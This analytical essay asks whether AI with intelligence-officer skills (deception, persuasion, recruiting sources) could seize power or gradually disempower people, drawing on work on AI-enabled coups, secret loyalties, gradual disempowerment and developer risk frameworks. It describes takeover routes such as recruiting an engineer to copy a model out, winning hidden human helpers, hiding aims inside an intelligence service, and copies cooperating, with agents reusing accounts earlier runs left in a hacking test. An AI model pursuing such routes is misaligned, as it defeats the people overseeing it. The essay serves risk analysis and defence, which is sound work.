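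In his Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues that AI would not need superhuman abilities to defeat humanity. He imagines a system that can do anything a person can do remotely. Training it would take so much computing power that its developer could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves. Karnofsky compares these copies to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He assumes that the AI systems want to defeat humanity and will coordinate to do it, and leaves why they would to other essays.

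Carlsmith connected particular tasks to power in his 2021 report, which counts strategy and persuasion among the tasks that bring it. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, listed nine dangerous capabilities that developers should test for. Five of them overlap with intelligence work:

| Dangerous capability | Part of the description | Closest intelligence work |
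|---|---|---|
| Political strategy | Modelling many actors well enough to gain and use political influence | All-source analysis |
| Deception | Predicting how a lie will affect someone and remembering what to withhold | Keeping up an officer's cover |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Convincing people to do things they otherwise wouldn't, including unethical acts | Recruiting a source |
| Long-horizon planning | Adapting a plan of many steps when an adversary interferes | Handling a source |
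| Self-proliferation | Escaping the developer's control, for instance by suborning an engineer | Recruiting an insider |

The remaining four are hacking, acquiring weapons, developing AI and situational awareness.

Shevlane and colleagues give high scores in forecasting competitions on world affairs as an example of political strategy. The best AI systems now forecast about as well as superforecasters, so by that measure they already have some of this capability. But predicting a cabinet's decision doesn't require the ability to change it, which someone seeking power needs.

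### Whether "nearly all paid work" includes espionage

A measure of paid work can miss these jobs. OpenAI's *GDPval* benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations that together earn about $3 trillion a year, but not intelligence analysts, targeting officers, collection managers or case officers. Its occupations come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each sector, it takes up to five occupations with the highest total wages among those in which at least 60% of the work is digital. They include private detectives, police supervisors and journalists, whose work overlaps with that of targeting officers and case officers.

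The basic reason for the omission is that the study used official wage data, which leave out the CIA and several similar agencies, so it could not have picked case officers however much they earned. The occupation's small size doesn't fully explain the omission, since private detectives were picked even though they earn only $2.39 billion a year in total.

Adding more occupations may not help much. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) describes an extension to 80 occupations that adds purchasing managers and environmental scientists, among others. The new occupations come from O*NET, which has no separate entry for case officers.

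Suppose that 20,000 Americans do the five intelligence jobs and earn $100,000 each (both numbers are invented), for a total of $2 billion. An AI that can do everything in GDPval's 44 occupations but none of the intelligence work could still do more than 99.9% of the combined work, measured by wages. A definition based on wages or the number of tasks is therefore almost no help in judging whether AI can do a small job that matters a lot.

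GDPval also leaves out tasks that require communication between people, a lot of tacit knowledge or access to personal data. Such tasks make up most of a case officer's job and much of a targeting officer's. The benchmark gives the model the context it needs. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what was missing. Models have improved since then, but even a perfect score on GDPval would not show that a model could persuade people.

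One could avoid the problem by defining the AI as able to do every paid job. That would make the second premise true by definition, but nobody could say an AI had reached this level without first testing it on a case officer's work.

The better defence of the premise is that other jobs, such as sales and journalism, need many of the same skills. The argument is persuasive for research and first contact, but less so for keeping a frightened person's loyalty for years, which few other jobs require.

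### Other ends and many copies

Human officers have often used their skills against their own side. Mulligan mentions Harold Nicholson, a CIA instructor who sold the names of the agency's trainees to Moscow. The case supports the claim that skills can serve other ends, but Nicholson also depended heavily on access. He knew the names because he worked for the CIA, and they were worth money only because a foreign service wanted them.

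Training a model to refuse certain uses of a skill doesn't remove the skill, and someone with a copy of the model may be able to remove the refusal. Shevlane and colleagues therefore recommend treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm if someone misused it or it had bad aims. This is a sensible rule for choosing precautions, but it doesn't show that misuse or bad aims are likely.

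The claim about copies is strongest for work that consists of reading and planning. A human conspirator who needs a hundred analysts has to trust a hundred people. An AI could use copies of itself, which would probably share its aims and would not need to be paid. In AISI's hacking test, some agents used accounts that an earlier one had left for them, which is a little evidence that separate runs can already cooperate without permission.

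Copies are also vulnerable in a way that human conspirators aren't, because a developer that catches one copy trying to recruit an engineer can study that model and shut down the rest. Millions of copies would make secret recruiting safe only if they made the system better at choosing whom to approach.

### What officers get from their institutions

If the service dismissed the case officer who recruited the Tarvian army pharmacist, the officer would have the same skills but no budget, no files, no diplomatic passport and no colleagues to check the pharmacist's story. Even if the pharmacist kept reporting, the officer would have no army or government to act on the information.

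In 1953, a small CIA team worked with British intelligence to organise the coup that overthrew Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh. The team relied on money, a network of contacts that the British had built up over years, and the backing of two governments. It also relied on Iranian army officers, whose tanks attacked Mossadegh's house. An AI with the team's skills but none of these things would probably have achieved very little.

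Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a broader version of this objection in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to be transformative and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. For example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years. They complain that many AI company leaders, and some of the industry's strongest critics, assume that superintelligence would overcome such obstacles.

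Two of the three had taken a similar view in AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology*. They expected people and organisations to stay in control even when AI is far more advanced, and controlling AI to become a growing part of people's work.

If they are right, an AI that persuaded a Tarvian minister to support it would still not control Tarvia, because the minister would need a budget, officials to carry out orders and soldiers who didn't object. However, much of the evidence for slow change comes from cases where people want to use a technology lawfully. A drug company waits for a trial to end because it needs approval, whereas people staging a coup don't seek approval. They still need other people to obey them, so institutions remain an obstacle, but institutions may not slow a coup as much as they slow a new drug.

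Institutions can also remove their own obstacles, as the CIA is doing by cutting the time it takes to buy software. Kapoor and colleagues think institutions are an important source of stability but need serious reform to remain one.

### Whether the defenders' AI would help

Defenders will have AI too. A counterintelligence officer could use it to look for signs of recruitment, and an assistant that read the pharmacist's messages could warn that a new friend was asking odd questions. Kapoor and colleagues expect very capable models to remain widely available, which is partly why they want more effort put into resilience.

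Karnofsky considers the idea that widespread access to AI would create a balance of power. He replies that this wouldn't help if the AI systems all had different goals from humans and were willing to coordinate, because the defenders' own systems would then work against them. The outcome would depend on the total number and resources of the AIs compared with those of humans.

This reply is correct if its assumption holds, but the assumption is a large one. Systems from rival developers might well make the same mistakes, as the six models misled by impossible statistics did, but that doesn't mean they share a goal. Copies of a single model are a more serious concern, because if a service uses one copy to recruit sources and another to watch for abuses, both may have the same hidden aims.

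A developer has its newest model before anyone else does, so widespread access gives less protection against a model that misbehaves inside the company that built it.

### Borrowing an institution

An AI would not need to build its own institution if it could use one that already relied on it. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes a related argument about human leaders. In the past, anyone who wanted to seize power needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and officials who could refuse. A leader who could replace them with AI would need far fewer accomplices.

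The report describes three dangers. Leaders could make AI systems loyal to themselves instead of to the law or the institution. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that others then adopt. A small group could have exclusive access to capabilities that are very useful for planning and carrying out a coup.

Secret loyalty is the danger most similar to an AI acting for itself. Suppose Tarvia's intelligence service uses one system to decide which reports analysts see, draft their assessments and suggest people to recruit. If that system had aims of its own, it could suggest recruiting someone useful to it. The case officer and the source would both believe they were working for Tarvia, so the system wouldn't need to find money or offer anyone a convincing cover story.

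An AI system working inside an intelligence service would have the service's budget, files and legal cover, which is the best reply to the objection about institutions. But it would also have supervisors and logs, and its advice would have to look reasonable. If it kept warning of attacks that never came, people would eventually notice. It would be least likely to be caught when its own aims required only small changes to what the service was already doing.

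Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models not to help with coups, to check models for hidden loyalties, and to share powerful capabilities among several parties so that no small group has sole access to them. The US government's policy of buying from several suppliers might help a little, although it has a different purpose. A disloyal model has less influence if another company's model checks the same reports.

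### Needing only a few helpers

An AI without an institution's resources might be able to rely on a few human helpers instead. Karnofsky suggests that AI systems could win human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises to treat them well after a takeover. The allies could buy property and rent servers. Because these would officially belong to humans, the authorities might find it hard to tell that anything was wrong.

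How plausible this is depends on how many helpers the system needs and how often people report it. If *s* is again the chance that an approach wins a helper, *r* is the chance that somebody reports it, and the approaches are independent, then:

chance of winning *k* helpers before the first report = (s ÷ (s + r))ᵏ

| How likely people are to agree | 1 helper | 3 helpers | 10 helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
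| One-fifth as likely as to report | 17% | 0.5% | almost 0% |
| As likely as to report | 50% | 13% | 0.1% |
| Ten times as likely as to report | 91% | 75% | 39% |

An AI that approached people more or less at random would therefore do very badly, even if it needed only a few helpers. It would have to find people who already sympathised with it, or hire people who didn't know what they were helping with.

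But people who don't know what they are helping with can do only tasks that pass for ordinary business, such as renting a server. Copying a secret model out of an AI company is much harder to disguise. An engineer who could do it would be more useful than a hundred people running errands, but would also be more likely to recognise the recruitment attempt and report it.

### Sudden takeover and gradual disempowerment

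*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could also lose power without anybody seizing it. Governments and companies serve human interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI replaces people in these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want, and people will be less able to make them do so.

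| | Sudden takeover | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Does an AI have to want power? | Yes, or a person using it does | No |
| Does it need secret human helpers? | Probably, unless AI already controls enough servers, money or weapons | No |
| What does it need from intelligence agencies? | Nothing, though access to one would help | That they come to rely on AI |
| Which skills matter most? | Deceiving, recruiting and directing people | Sorting, summarising and drafting |
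| What might give warning? | A reported approach or an unexplained server | Staff who can no longer do or check the work |

In an intelligence service, gradual disempowerment could begin with a system that sorts reports well. Managers hire fewer junior analysts because the system also writes good drafts. Ten years later, few people have enough experience to tell when a draft is wrong. The minister uses another AI system to summarise the assessments and approves whatever it recommends because the advice is usually good. All of this could happen without anyone lying, through decisions that were each reasonable at the time.

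Fewer staff would also make coups easier. An intelligence chief who wants to spy on political opponents currently needs officers to do it, and they can refuse, resign or tell a court. A chief with a small staff and software that carries out any instruction would face fewer obstacles. So gradual disempowerment could end in a sudden seizure of power, by a person or by an AI.

Ministers can rely on an expert without losing power to one, as long as they can still reject the advice, replace the adviser and find somebody else who understands the subject. An agency that kept enough trained people to make this possible could use a lot of AI without giving up control.

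Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi also doubt that AI can remove people from government so completely. In their 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *AI as Social Technology*, they argue that even artificial general intelligence does not promise a bureaucracy without humans.

The argument that institutions change slowly is much more reassuring about sudden takeover than about gradual disempowerment, which could happen at whatever speed institutions change. Slow change would at least give people time to notice and respond. Kapoor and colleagues want to use that time to reform institutions, and someone worried about gradual disempowerment would want roughly the same.

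Testing models for dangerous skills would give little warning. An AI that could not have recruited the pharmacist might still write summaries so good that a government stops reading anything else. Shevlane and colleagues leave out such "structural risks", which depend on how AI interacts with society, because tests of a model reveal less about them.

### How developers treat manipulation

AI developers publish frameworks that set out which capabilities they consider dangerous and what they will do when a model has them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have treated manipulation differently in theirs.

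OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories in the first version of its framework. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced these with three categories and dropped persuasion. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that recent models had already reached "medium" risk for persuasion under the old system. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through measures such as its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators instead of a core risk.

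OpenAI brought manipulation back in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in 2026 to explain how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. The document sets three tiers of risk each for hacking, for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation, which it calls "exploratory". OpenAI thinks monitoring models after release may address this risk better than testing them beforehand. The company still bases its management of the most serious risks on the older framework, which leaves out persuasion.

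Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Under the April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in ways that could reasonably lead to severe harm. The company calls this threshold exploratory. It recommends fairly strong but not the strictest protection against theft of such a model, because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself.

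Google DeepMind (2026) also tested manipulation on people. Researchers randomly assigned participants to conditions with AI, with or without explicit steering, or to a comparison without AI, and then measured changes in their attitudes and behaviour. They assessed both how well manipulation worked and how readily the model attempted it.

Monitoring is a reasonable defence against influence campaigns, which need many accounts and usually take time. It can also catch some recruiters, as it did for Anthropic in the Syrian case. But it can't cover a model running on somebody else's computers, and it may come too late if one successful approach is enough to do the damage.

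Both companies' rules on manipulation mainly cover people using a model to influence others on a large scale. The companies deal separately with models that evade human control. OpenAI's definition of loss of control includes acts by a model that would count as extortion if a human committed them, so it would cover an AI that blackmailed an executive. But the tiers describe skills such as completing complex projects and avoiding detection, and do not mention recruiting people.

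An AI that persuaded one engineer to copy it out of the company could therefore be hard to classify, because it would not have changed public opinion and might not have needed exceptional technical skill. Google DeepMind's threshold could cover it, since a single conversation can be a high-stakes situation, but the company lists that threshold under misuse by humans. In a more direct test, a model would spend several weeks trying to win over volunteers who play employees of a simulated company and are paid for reporting anything suspicious. The developer could measure how many agreed to help before the first report.

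### Meeting in person if AI compromises communications

These skills could also help people resist a takeover. Mulligan considers what would happen if AI systems escaped human control and compromised phones and email. People would find it hard to organise a response, because they couldn't be sure who had sent a message or whether it was private. Case officers have long dealt with similar problems without electronics, by meeting sources briefly or leaving messages for them to collect. Ordinary people have easier ways to communicate, but Mulligan points out that they might lose them after such an incident.

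He also thinks governments will keep information about "off-switches" for AI on systems that AI can't reach, or hide it from AI in some other way. An AI that wanted this information might have to get it from a person, and so might a government that wanted to know whether a rival could still shut its systems down.

Meeting in person has serious limits as a defence. An AI that had taken over the phone network might well have access to street cameras too, and Mulligan himself expects software to get better at reading lips. Word of mouth is also slow. If one person started with a plan and everyone who knew it told two more people each day, it would take six days to reach 729 people. If one person in a thousand was secretly helping the AI, there would be a better than even chance that the 729 included at least one such helper.

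It would work better for a small group, such as the people who run a country's power stations and data centres. They would have to agree in advance where to meet and whose instructions to trust, since they could no longer settle these things safely by phone.
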